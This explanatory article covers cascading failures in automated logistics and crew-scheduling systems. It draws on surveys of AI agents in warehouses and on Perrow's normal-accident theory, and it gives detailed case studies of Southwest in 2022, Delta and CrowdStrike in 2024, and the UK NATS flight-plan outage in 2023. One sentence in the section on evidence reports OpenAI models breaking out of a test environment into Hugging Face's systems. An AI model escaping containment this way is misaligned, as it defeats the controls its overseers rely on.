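# Cascading failure in AI-run logistics and productivity systems, its diagnosis, and recovery by hand

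## What automated logistics systems do and how they come to depend on each other

Automated logistics systems are programs that companies use to forecast sales, order stock, run warehouses, plan transport and schedule staff. Each program relies on records that other programs have written, so an error in one can reappear several steps away as a wrong order, a half-empty truck or a shift of workers with nothing to do. A cascading failure occurs when a fault in one part makes the parts that depend on it fail in turn, and it can happen without an attacker or bad intentions. Many of these programs are conventional software that follows rules people wrote in advance. Some are now AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions, such as placing orders, rather than only giving advice.

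### From the till to the loading dock

Demand-planning software uses a supermarket's till records to estimate, for example, how many bottles of shampoo customers will buy in the coming days. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a joint statement that grew out of a book by 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, describes forecasting models that draw on hundreds of variables, including promotions, weather and season. Many of these models use machine learning, which finds patterns in past data without hand-written rules. However, the statement cites work by Bonilla and colleagues (2023) in which machine learning did not consistently beat classical statistics.

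The forecast goes to an ordering program, often part of the company's enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, the central system for purchases, stock and accounts. Learning-based ordering exists, but simple "order-up-to" rules remain the workhorses. Such a rule fits on one line:

order = target level − (stock on hand + stock on order)

The target is the forecast of sales until the next delivery, plus a margin for error. Suppose the target is 96 bottles, the shelf holds 20 and the record lists 24 more on the way. The shop is 52 short, and since the shampoo comes in cases of 24, the program orders three cases. If the 24 on the way never left the supplier and nobody corrected the record, the shop needs 76 bottles, or four cases, but the program still orders three. The program applied its rule correctly to an incorrect system state, which is the software's record of where goods, vehicles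 and people are and what the company has promised.

Because goods ship in whole cases, some forecasting errors change a shipment and others have no effect. In an example from *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, three cases go out whether the forecast is 63.5 or 65.3 units. But a need of 73 units instead of 72 requires a fourth case. In large plans with many such thresholds, small forecasting errors can change the whole decision.

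The order then reaches a warehouse management system, such as SAP Extended Warehouse Management, which looks up where the shampoo is and issues picking tasks to workers or robots. At Amazon and the Chinese retailer JD.com, fleets of mobile robots adjust their routes and tasks as orders and available machines change. Such fleets are not typical of the industry. In ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?*, Paul Miller of the research firm Forrester says that most physical automation in factories and logistics "isn't actually 'autonomous' at all", and that either a person steers it remotely or it follows a fixed program.

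A transport management system, such as Oracle Transportation Management, then takes the list of packed cases with their weights, destinations and promised times, chooses carriers, groups loads and sets routes. If the warehouse record marks the shampoo as ready at six and the cases are not on the dock, the truck either waits or leaves without them. Ordering also depends on the later stages, since a sensible ordering policy has to allow for transport costs and warehouse capacity. MIT CTL, the Center for Transportation & Logistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a simulator with the warehouse-equipment and software company Mecalux that tests replenishment policies against forecast demand, transport costs and warehouse capacity together. The simulator works away from live operations, but its inputs give a fair picture of these dependencies.

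Most large retailers schedule the people who pick, load and shelve goods with workforce management software, from suppliers such as UKG, Zebra Reflexis and Ceridian Dayforce, which turns hourly demand forecasts, staff availability and labour law into a rota. Amazon has automated more of this work. According to HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, which relays Business Insider's reporting on internal documents, one Amazon program (Doplers) calculates how many staff a site needs, another recommends moving workers between areas, and a third logs what support staff do. According to an engineer's biography in AWS's *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, another platform handles labour planning at more than 100 North American sort centres, with "hands-off-the-wheel" planning as the goal.

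Some of Amazon's warehouse managers asked engineers to switch the staffing controls off. They complained that the software pulled people away after brief dips in parcel volume, and that some staff stood idle while the systems finished synchronising. The second complaint is a small example of programs depending on each other. According to HuffPost, Amazon replied that this is a test at a small number of US sites and that managers still make the final staffing decisions. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes managers who repeatedly overrode the recommendations and found loopholes to add staff hours.

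According to Amazon's documents, nobody can measure an algorithm's accuracy while people keep overruling it. Research on retail scheduling by Kwon and colleagues, summarised in *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, associates managers' overrides with higher labour productivity, because managers know things about the day and the people that the software does not record. These claims can both be true, since an override may rescue today's shift and still spoil the measurement. Overriding the software is also one of the few ways a person can stop a bad number from passing further down the chain.

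These dependencies can also form a loop. Retailers increasingly let software set prices, in some cases within seconds of stock running short. If a stock record wrongly shows a shortage, the software can raise the price of shampoo, which cuts sales. The lower sales then feed into the next forecast, where the error looks like weak demand.

### How much of this AI decides today

What AI does in logistics depends heavily on which systems count as AI. In MHL News' *Warehouses Moving to Operational Deployment of AI*, the research firm Gartner distinguishes "traditional" AI from semi-autonomous agents. Traditional AI forecasts demand, plans labour, optimises routes and manages stock, and has long been used in logistics. The agents recommend or partly carry out multistep jobs under human oversight. The surveys below mostly concern agents.

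The largest of these surveys, by MIT's Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab and Mecalux, drew nearly 2,000 responses from supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries. Mecalux sells warehouse systems, so it has a stake in the result. MHL News' *AI Will Make 25% of Warehouse Decisions for 50% of Companies* reports the findings. MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* covers a survey of 1,000 senior executives by Capgemini, a consultancy with a similar stake. In August 2025, Indago, a research community of supply chain executives, asked its members how much autonomy they would be comfortable giving an AI agent in transport. Talking Logistics' *Can We Really Trust and Control AI?* gives the percentages from that survey but not the number of respondents.

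| Survey | What firms report doing | What they expect or would accept |
|---|---|---|
| MIT and Mecalux, in MHL News | 56% report AI agents in large-scale use or full integration | 57% expect AI to make or execute more than a quarter of operational warehouse decisions by 2028 |
| Capgemini, in MHL News | 22% have piloted or implemented AI agents, up from 16% in 2025 | A quarter think their supply chains will run with full automation in three to five years; in 2025 the share was 37% |
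| Indago, in Talking Logistics | No figure | None would accept full autonomy; 65% want people to approve exceptions, 35% want people to evaluate every proposal |

The figures for present use are hard to reconcile. Mecalux used the stricter criterion, large-scale use, yet found more than twice the share that Capgemini found for pilots and implementations combined. Warehouse professionals and senior executives may mean different things by an agent, or the two samples may contain different kinds of firms. The surveys therefore don't support a single figure for how many companies run on AI agents.

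Among the agent uses that Mecalux's respondents described, 51% involve moving inventory without human approval and 42% involve correcting data without it. Only 22% allow agents to make commitments to customers without approval, and 12% allow financial decisions. These are shares of uses, not of companies or of all warehouse decisions. The limits seem sensible for avoiding an embarrassing promise or a large bill, but they are less reassuring given the shampoo example. Every later program works from the stock record, and an agent with permission to correct data can change that record without anyone reviewing the change.

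Indago's finding that none of its respondents wanted full autonomy does not necessarily contradict this. The most common arrangement in the Mecalux survey is "human-on-the-loop", where the AI acts within set limits while employees monitor it and can step in. That is close to the semi-autonomous option that 65% of Indago's members preferred. But Indago measured comfort with a proposal in transport, while Mecalux asked about practice in warehouses. The widely quoted "quarter of decisions" is a forecast by potential buyers of the systems. Indago, Mecalux and Capgemini did not count actual decisions, so the share that AI makes today remains unknown.

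### Cascades, common causes, coupling and opacity

Suppose an AI agent deletes the stock record for a pallet of shampoo because it looks like a duplicate. The ordering program then buys another pallet. The warehouse system has no free slot for it, the unloading bay backs up, and trucks carrying other goods miss their departure times. In this cascading failure, every program after the agent works as designed.

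In a common-cause failure, several parts fail at once because they share a component, design, model or supplier. From the shop floor, this can look like a cascade. Two rival supermarkets that rent the same forecasting model may both misjudge demand in the same unusual holiday week, even if they never exchange data. Something similar happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when automated forecasting, replenishment and routing that had worked in steady conditions faltered at many firms because the models were trained on past patterns that included nothing like the pandemic. Cutting a link between systems can stop a cascade but not a common-cause failure, and a spare of the same make is likely to fail along with the original.

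Systems are tightly coupled when the links between them are so fast, and have so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. At a cross-dock, workers move cases straight from an arriving truck to a departing one with no storage in between, so a late arrival soon causes a late departure. A shop with a week's shampoo in the back room would barely notice the same delay, because its stock provides slack. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* lists smaller inventory buffers among the measurable improvements that AI start-ups have delivered. Smaller buffers do save money, but they leave a company less time to catch a mistake. They also absorb less of the bullwhip effect, the growth of swings in orders as they pass from shops up to factories.

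A system is opaque when its operators cannot tell from outside why it acted as it did. If software moves two packers off a busy line, the manager may not be able to tell whether the reason was a good forecast, a stale parcel count or a rule about breaks. Conventional software can be opaque when several programs interact, but AI models add other difficulties. Their outputs rarely come with an explanation, their accuracy can fall as conditions change without triggering an alarm, and a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so running the case again may not reproduce the fault.

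People then have to guess how far to trust the machine, and their employers can influence that guess. In experiments by Nikpayam and colleagues (2024), cited in *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, managers were more likely to blame workers who rejected an AI's advice, even when the workers were right. A warehouse employee who expects to be blamed may let an order through even when it looks wrong.

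### Normal accidents and the reply to them

The sociologist Charles Perrow did the most to develop the idea that coupling makes accidents worse. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his study of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that large systems always contain small faults. Where the parts interact in complex ways, two or three of these faults will eventually combine in a way that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow at the time. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested that it had closed, and operators who believed the reactor had too much water cut back the emergency cooling. If the system is also tightly coupled, problems spread faster than people can understand them.

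Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. He argued that adding safety devices may not prevent them, since each device adds parts and interactions. He also did not think better management could remove the problem. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires central control and strict procedure, and he doubted that one organisation could do both.

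His chart of industries placed most manufacturing and the post office in the safest corner, with simple sequences and loose links. Rail transport also had simple sequences, but its links were tight. Logistics software arguably shifts these positions, because programs that rewrite each other's records make interactions more complex and smaller buffers tighten the links.

The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organisations that should have been dangerous by Perrow's argument but rarely had serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. Their 1987 study of carriers found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations if he saw danger.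 When the pace rose, decisions moved from the senior officer to whoever knew the job best. Constant training and overlapping checks kept this system working. An organisation can apparently alternate between centralised and decentralised control, which Perrow had doubted.

Neither side won outright. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), found a series of alarming near-misses, and sided more with Perrow. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist of industrial accidents, objected in 1999 that Perrow never said how to measure complexity or coupling, so nobody can tell in advance which systems the theory covers. He also doubted Perrow's central example, Three Mile Island, because a similar valve had stuck open at another American plant in 1977 and an organisation that learned from its warnings could have been ready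 for the accident.

For logistics, the weak point in the optimistic reply is its cost. An aircraft carrier's crew drills all the time, and the navy pays for overlapping duties. A distribution company that automates to save labour has a reason to cut both the drills and the overlap, and its staff lose daily practice in the work the software has taken over. Perrow's theory is also weak here because it gives no rate of failure, so an outage every ten years would fit it as well as one every month.

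### Why the evidence comes from both incidents and experiments

The breakdowns at Southwest Airlines in December 2022, in UK air traffic control in August 2023 and in Amazon's cloud in October 2025 all happened in conventional automation. AI agents are newer and have a much shorter public record. About three in four of the AI applications in the Mecalux survey had been at their current stage for less than a year, and only 36% of the agent uses described had produced significant, measured and documented gains. A company that has not measured an agent's benefits probably lacks a good log of the failures it causes, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether an AI agent caused a given disruption.

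Talking Logistics returned to its survey because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a provider of open-source AI tools. The incident bears on whether companies can keep agents within limits, but it was not a logistics failure and doesn't show how a warehouse would cope with one.

Experiments fill part of the gap, because researchers can put AI agents in charge of a simulated supply chain, run it many times, and change one thing to see which decision did the damage. No company would allow this with real stock. But a simulation usually leaves out the missing driver, the full loading bay and the supplier who won't answer the phone. Evidence of how long people need to find a fault, restart the work and clear the backlog has to come from real incidents, even though those involved an older kind of software. The fear that a failure of AI agents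 could be unrecoverable therefore combines evidence from simulated agent failures with evidence from real recoveries after older software failed, and nobody has yet observed the two together.

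## Southwest in 2022 and Delta in 2024: airlines that lost track of their crews

Southwest Airlines in December 2022 and Delta Air Lines in July 2024 each cancelled thousands of flights because they no longer had a usable record of where their crews were. Southwest's breakdown began with a snowstorm and Delta's with a faulty software update. Both involved conventional automation, not AI agents.

### What crew-scheduling software has to know

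Crew-scheduling software matches pilots and cabin crew to flights. Weeks ahead, it links flights into trips of several days, called pairings, which start and end at the crew's home airport. When the airline delays or cancels flights on the day, a recovery program searches for crew members who can cover the gaps. Every match must comply with legal limits on working hours. Under US rules, two pilots may fly for up to eight or nine hours in a duty period, depending on when they start. The limit for the whole duty period ranges from nine to fourteen hours, and each pilot needs ten hours of rest before the next one.

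The program can check these limits only if its system state is correct, with the right airport for each person and the right start times for their duty and rest. Suppose the record places a captain in Baltimore while she is snowed in at Denver. The software assigns her a flight out of Baltimore, and the airline cancels it at the gate because nobody turns up to command it. The first officer and cabin crew are now out of place too, and the aircraft never reaches the crew waiting for it in the next city, so several more records are wrong.

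### How Southwest's records fell behind

Winter Storm Elliott hit Denver, Southwest's largest station, on the evening of 21 December 2022, bringing heavy snow and a temperature of −8°F (−22°C). *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023), the chief operating officer's account to the US Senate, describes the disruption in detail. Southwest cancelled almost its entire Denver schedule until the morning of 23 December. It did the same at Chicago Midway, its second-largest station, from midday on the 22nd until the end of the 23rd. Among other problems, Southwest had too little de-icing equipment, and the cold affected the jet bridges' hydraulics.

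A quarter of Southwest's flight crews start and end their trips at these two airports, and most trips last three days. So a crew that couldn't leave Denver on Thursday also left its Friday and Saturday flights without a crew, including flights between cities with no snow.

Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well before departure. As the storm moved east, communication between its control centre, stations and crew schedulers deteriorated, and it began cancelling flights at short notice. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, told the same Senate hearing in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that on 22 December this forced schedulers to redo the next day's plan, which they had already built around delays, duty limits and rest periods.

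The airline also planned its aircraft and crews separately. The Baker, a program built in-house, worked out how to change flights and reroute aircraft and passengers, using very little information about crews. SkySolver, a program made by GE Aerospace, then searched for pilots and flight attendants, handling each group independently. According to Murray, by 23 December the Baker was producing recovery plans that did not fit the available crews, and SkySolver's solutions could contradict those plans.

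On 24 December the crew schedulers told the dispatchers that they could not handle any more queries. Pilots and flight attendants had to telephone to report where they were and get new instructions, and those who got through spent hours on hold. The records stopped being useful at this point because, as Watterson explained, schedulers could not update individual assignments in time, and the software could not reassign anyone without those updates. Even a correct report could be out of date by the time a scheduler entered it, because a pilot who was available at the start of a three-hour wait might have run out of duty time by the end.

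Southwest's software kept running throughout, but the airline's chief executive, Bob Jordan, later told Axios that the software was having to solve "problems that were already in the past".

Other parts of the operation then failed. The team that booked hotels for crews could not keep up, so crews competed with stranded passengers for rooms. This delayed the rest they legally needed before flying again. The union estimates that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours at some point during the disruption. Southwest also flew 517 empty aircraft to reunite planes and crews, many on routes where it had just cancelled the passenger flight.

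On 26 December Southwest gave up repairing the schedule flight by flight and cancelled two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. Watterson told staff that night that schedulers were routing crews with pencil and paper. Flying a third of the schedule led to far fewer new changes and gave staff time to move crews and aircraft to where they were needed. The airline resumed its full schedule on 30 December with few problems.

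The reset worked, but it was crude. According to Murray, Southwest cancelled every flight it considered uncrewed, although very few of them lacked an assigned captain and first officer. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers. One pilot travelled only as a passenger for five days, and then the airline left him in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from his base.

### The cost, and the dispute over the cause

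According to the US Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), Southwest "cancelled or significantly delayed" more than 16,900 flights between 21 December and 2 January, affecting over two million passengers. The department's press release, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), describes all 16,900 as cancelled, which is close to the union's count of 16,700 cancellations. *Southwest hit by record $140M fine for holiday service meltdown in 2022* (Muntean and Isidore, 2023) puts the cancellations at nearly half the airline's schedule for the period.

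The disruption cost Southwest about $800 million in the last quarter of 2022, according to FlightGlobal, and contributed to a quarterly loss of $220 million. Lost bookings in early 2023 brought the total cost to about $1.2 billion before tax.

The $140 million penalty was a record for a consumer-protection case, but only $35 million of it was payable in cash. The US Department of Transportation credited Southwest with $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given out and $72 million for issuing $90 million in vouchers to future passengers. In December 2025 the department waived the last $11 million of the cash, so Southwest paid the Treasury $24 million. According to *Order 2025-12-4* (2025), the department granted the waiver because Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its operations centre and risen from sixth to third in punctuality among the ten largest US airlines. The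 department attributes the improvement to the spending, although a ranking also depends on how the other nine airlines perform.

The penalty covers late refunds, late flight notifications and a call centre that callers could not reach, but not the cause of the network's collapse. The department closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without a finding, and Southwest denied breaking any law. The most detailed accounts of the cause therefore come from the airline's management and its pilots' union, which both had an interest in how blame was assigned.

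Watterson admitted that Southwest was not resilient enough for such a winter storm and said the crew software had no way to resolve a large backlog of broken pairings. Jordan maintained that the disruption was a weather event that then overwhelmed the technology. Murray blamed years of neglect. He said the union had warned about crew scheduling since 2014, and he pointed to October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to over 2,200 cancellations and cost the airline $75 million.

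Elliott's severity is unlikely to be the main explanation, since much more ordinary weather had caused a smaller version of the same failure in 2021. FlightGlobal also reported that other airlines recovered quickly from Elliott. On 27 and 28 December, Southwest accounted for close to nine in ten US cancellations, though by then it was cancelling flights deliberately to reset its operations.

Murray himself told the Senate that other airlines used SkySolver during the storm without trouble, so old software can't be the whole explanation either. Southwest probably differed in how it supplied the program with information. It cancelled flights at short notice, planned aircraft and crews separately, and took position reports over a jammed telephone line. Some people blamed the collapse on Southwest's practice of flying aircraft from city to city instead of back to a hub, but the union rejected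 that explanation.

### Delta and the CrowdStrike update

Delta's breakdown started with CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security program that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends out small files of new detection rules without changing the program. The sensor also contains machine-learning models, but according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault was in the handling of the detection rules, which CrowdStrike's engineers write.

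The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule with 21 fields but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare against them. Nobody noticed, because every test and early rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required the 21st value. The sensor tried to read it from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. An automated check had passed the rule because the check was also set up for 21 values.

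CrowdStrike did not release the rule in stages, so the problem did not show up in a small group of customers first. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), 8.5 million computers crashed. This was a common-cause failure, in which banks, broadcasters and airlines that had no dealings with each other went down within hours because they all ran the same component. Computers running Linux or macOS kept working.

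CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Machines that had already crashed often could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers manually, according to RTTNews' *Delta Air Reportedly Expects CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $500 Mln* (2024). Across all customers, CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) shows more than 97% of Windows sensors back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The remaining gap was within the usual weekly variation.

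Delta's flights took days to recover. The airline cancelled about 7,000 of them, and the disruption affected 1.3 million customers, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026). According to the company's filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), refunds and compensation reduced revenue by $380 million, customer costs and extra crew costs added $170 million in expenses, and the cancelled flights saved $50 million in fuel, for a net cost of $500 million.

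Restarting a server restores the program and its last saved records, but not what happened while it was down. During the outage, Delta's crews ran out of duty time or got stuck in the wrong city, and staff had to enter all of these changes before the software could assign crews reliably. Delta said at the time that its crew-tracking tool could not process the number of changes the shutdown had caused, and that it needed more time and manual work to resynchronize than any other system. Southwest's software had kept running while Delta's computers had gone down, but both airlines ended up with crew records too out of date to use.

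### What Delta and CrowdStrike say about each other

Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta mainly accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, alleging that it sent out the update with barely any testing and no staged release, and installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike and Microsoft reply that Delta recovered slowly because its IT was outdated and it refused their help.

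In August 2024 Microsoft's lawyer added that Delta's crew system appeared to run on other suppliers' machines, such as IBM's, rather than on Windows. If that is right, the update may never have disabled the crew system directly, and the volume of changes may have overwhelmed it, much as at Southwest. Delta answered that about 60% of its critical applications, including backup systems, depended on Windows and CrowdStrike. Backups that share a fault with the main system offer little protection, as UK air traffic control also found in August 2023.

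Delta has a better case than CrowdStrike on how the outage began. CrowdStrike lists the lack of a staged release among its findings and has since given customers more control over when they receive new rules. But the same file crashed computers at Delta's competitors, and Reuters reports that other major carriers returned to normal much faster. CrowdStrike's mistake can explain why Delta stopped flying on 19 July, but not why it was still cancelling flights days after its competitors had recovered.

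No court or regulator has yet resolved this. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed much of the lawsuit to go ahead, including the gross negligence claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge narrowed Delta's fraud claim, as Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported. The case was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. The Department of Transportation opened an investigation into Delta but closed it without a penalty in November 2025. The closure became public only in June 2026. The conclusions the department gave Reuters concern refunds, baggage and help for passengers with disabilities, not the crew system.

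| | Southwest | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the failure | 21 December 2022 (storm); 24 December (crew scheduling) | 19 July 2024 |
| Cause found | By 26 December, when managers told staff that the software could not match crews to aircraft | 19 July, within 78 minutes, for the update; CrowdStrike's full analysis followed on 6 August |
| Service restored | 30 December | About 25 July |
| Backlog cleared | 30 December for crews; some reimbursement claims were still open on 9 February 2023 | About 25 July for crews |

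Both airlines took roughly six days to restore a normal schedule after losing track of their crews, although the cause of Delta's outage was known almost at once. Knowing the cause early evidently did little to shorten the work of locating crews.

### When new errors arrive faster than corrections

A small calculation shows how a backlog like this can outlast the event that caused it. The numbers are invented, since neither airline has published hourly counts. Suppose that an airline's schedulers can correct 60 crew records an hour and that an ordinary day brings 40 changes an hour. Then a storm brings 100 changes an hour for 12 hours. The backlog changes each hour as follows:

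next backlog = current backlog + new changes − corrections

The backlog grows by 40 an hour during the storm and reaches 480. Afterwards the schedulers have spare capacity for 20 an hour, so they clear it in 24 hours, twice as long as the storm lasted.

This version leaves out the captain who was in Denver when the record had her in Baltimore. Wrong records cause further errors, so suppose that every ten of them produce one more each hour. For simplicity, the effect starts only when the storm ends:

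next backlog = current backlog + new changes + (current backlog ÷ 10) − corrections

With 480 wrong records, the schedulers now face 40 ordinary changes and 48 knock-on errors an hour. They can correct only 60 of these 88, so the backlog keeps growing even though the weather has cleared. The tipping point is 200 wrong records, where 40 ordinary changes and 20 knock-on errors an hour take up all the schedulers' capacity. The backlog grows at an increasing rate above that point and shrinks without special measures below it.

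Cancelling two-thirds of the flights cuts the ordinary changes to about 13 an hour. It also cuts the knock-on errors by two-thirds, because a wrong record causes them only when the airline tries to use it for a flight.

| Backlog of wrong records | End of storm | 6 hours later | 12 hours later | 24 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full schedule, no knock-on errors | 480 | 360 | 240 | 0 |
| Full schedule, with knock-on errors | 480 | 696 | 1,079 | 2,958 |
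| Two-thirds of flights cancelled, with knock-on errors | 480 | 280 | 36 | 0 |

In this model, the longer the airline waits to cut flights, the longer it takes to recover. If it cancels two-thirds of its flights as soon as the storm ends, it clears the backlog in about 13 hours. If it waits 12 hours, the same cut takes about 45 hours to clear the backlog. After a little more than 15 hours, the backlog passes 1,400, and a two-thirds cut is no longer enough to shrink it.

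The model ignores the limit that an airline's number of crews puts on the backlog, and it holds the knock-on rate constant, though the rate surely varies from hour to hour. It also treats every correction as equally quick, though tired schedulers on a jammed telephone line slow down as the work piles up. Still, the model fits what happened at Southwest, where the crew problem grew worse after Denver and Midway had reopened and eased only once the airline cut its schedule. It also helps to explain how Delta could fall so far behind other airlines that had received the same faulty file, since a modest difference in the backlog or in the speed of correction can determine whether an airline passes the tipping point.

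After the collapse, according to Watterson, Southwest improved the tools that let crews report to schedulers electronically, arranged for extra staff to step in when a backlog first appears, and began work on software that can resolve many broken pairings at once. All three are ways to correct records faster. The airline also strengthened a dashboard that warns managers when the operation approaches set limits, and this may matter more. In the example, 10% more corrections would raise the tipping point only from 200 wrong records to 260. Just to stop a backlog of 480 from growing, the airline would need 88 corrections an hour, almost 50% more than its schedulers can make.

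## The UK air traffic failure of August 2023: a backup that failed in the same way

On 28 August 2023, one flight plan shut down both of the computers that process flight plans for UK air traffic control. The second computer was a backup, but it ran the same software and stopped for the same reason. NATS, the company that controls air traffic between UK airports, needed almost six hours to restore automatic processing, and airlines took about a week to recover. The software was conventional automation, not an AI agent.

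Two reports reconstruct the day in detail. NATS investigated its own failure, and a panel of four wrote the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) for the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator. The panel worked independently, although one member had spent about 20 years at NATS and almost as long at the regulator.

### How the software read the route

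A flight plan describes a route as a list of waypoints, which are named points on the map. The plan that caused the failure was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, passing over the UK. The airline had filed it correctly. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, converted it to a standard format, added waypoints to fill in the route and sent it to NATS.

At NATS's centre in Swanwick, Hampshire, a message switch called AMS-UK receives these plans and passes them to the flight-plan processor, a program called FPRSA-R. The processor picks out the UK part of each route and sends it to the system that supplies data to controllers' screens.

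The processor therefore had two versions of the route, the airline's original list and Eurocontrol's longer one. It found the waypoint where the flight would enter UK airspace, called APSOV. It then searched the longer list for an exit point, accepting only a waypoint whose name also appeared in the airline's list.

| Candidate exit point | Is the name in the airline's original plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
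| SITET | No | Rejected |
| ETRAT | No | Rejected |
| DVL (Deauville, in northern France) | Yes, but there DVL means Devil's Lake, in North Dakota | Accepted |

The processor now had a flight that left UK airspace over North Dakota, long before it entered.

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another, usually without causing trouble. According to NATS, this failure required six conditions at once, including that the two waypoints lay on either side of UK airspace and that the airline's plan omitted the real exit point. The same flight had operated before, but its track changed from day to day and had never produced this combination.

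iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage* called it a one-in-15-million flight plan, after the number of plans the processor had handled since it entered service in September 2018. That figure makes the software look safer than it was. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version and found that it would have set this plan aside for staff to handle and continued with the rest. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, had rewritten much of the software in 2021, and the check that would have caught the plan was not in the new version. So the version that failed had been in use for only about two of the five years.

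Both versions also lacked a rule from NATS's design guide that would have made the processor ignore duplicate waypoints that came before UK airspace. Frequentis Comsoft missed the rule when it wrote the code, almost five years before the failure. This omission is the root cause by the usual definition, which is the earliest fault whose removal would have prevented the failure. Testing did not reveal it because none of the many past and simulated flight plans used in the tests had this combination of waypoints.

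### Why the processor shut itself down

When the processor found the contradiction, it disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode so that controllers would not receive a false route. NATS defends this design, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. It also says the software could not pass the plan to a person, because the error interrupted the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. Frequentis Comsoft added that the system must not lose any message, since later messages often amend earlier ones.

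The Civil Aviation Authority's panel disagreed, concluding that the system should have been able to quarantine a flight plan that would otherwise stop it. The panel has the better case, since the 2018 version could have done something very similar with this plan. Shutting down kept one false route off the controllers' screens, but it also stopped the system from sending them correct ones.

The backup then took over and received the same plan. It carried out the same search, reached the same contradiction and shut down too. Both systems had shut down less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

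The backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which protect against a fire, a power cut or a broken disk. If each computer were down for one hour in every thousand (an invented figure) and their breakdowns were unrelated, both would be down together for only one hour in a million. That calculation does not apply to a common-cause failure such as a fault in their shared software, because any flight plan that stops the main computer will also stop the backup.

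One remedy is to run different software on the backup. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considers the development, integration and safety checks too expensive for flight plans. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic provider that does it for flight plans. Different software might also have failed, since a second team of programmers could have missed the same rule in the same guide.

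A simpler remedy would have been to keep the backup from processing a flight plan that had just stopped the main computer. Staff would then have had only that plan to enter by hand. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from processing it.

### Four and a half hours to find one message

The failure happened on a bank holiday, when NATS had no maintenance planned and so had fewer specialists on site. The duty engineers at Swanwick each covered 50 to 60 systems. A specialist who knew the failed system was on call at home. The design expert above him was not on a rota, and the manufacturer was the last resort.

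**08:32 to 09:32.** Alarms went off at once. The log entry showed when the processor had gone into maintenance mode but did not identify a flight plan, so it was little help. The duty engineers ran their checks and tried restarting the software at 08:59. At 09:06 they telephoned the specialist, who began guiding them remotely.

**09:32 to 11:32.** By 10:12 the engineers had run out of things to try remotely. The next step was to switch the servers off and on again, which only the specialist was qualified to do, so he set off for Swanwick. At 10:58 managers discussed bringing in the design expert, but nobody called the expert for almost another hour.

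**11:32 to 12:32.** The specialist arrived at 11:47, having taken 95 minutes to get there in heavy traffic. NATS contacted the design expert at 11:53. For the next 35 minutes the specialist led several full restarts, all of which failed.

The restarts could not have worked because of how the message switch stored flight plans. Its operator had followed procedure and set up a "pause queue" to hold back new plans, but the plan that had caused the failure was already in a separate "pending queue". This queue sends its messages automatically whenever there is a connection, and removes a message only when the processor confirms that it has dealt with it. Each time the engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the plan again, and the processor shut down before it could confirm.

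According to NATS, staff believed that the switch was sending nothing, so they wrongly ruled out a single flight plan as the cause and looked for a more complicated fault inside the processor. This is a case of opacity, since both systems were behaving as designed and the people restarting them could not see what was passing between them.

**12:32 to 13:32.** The design expert found an unfamiliar error message in the more detailed logs and at 12:39 called Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both the processor and the message switch. Its engineers saw from the logs that the same message kept arriving, and in a second call at 12:51 they discovered the pending queue. At 12:58 they told the switch's operator to move the queue's contents elsewhere.

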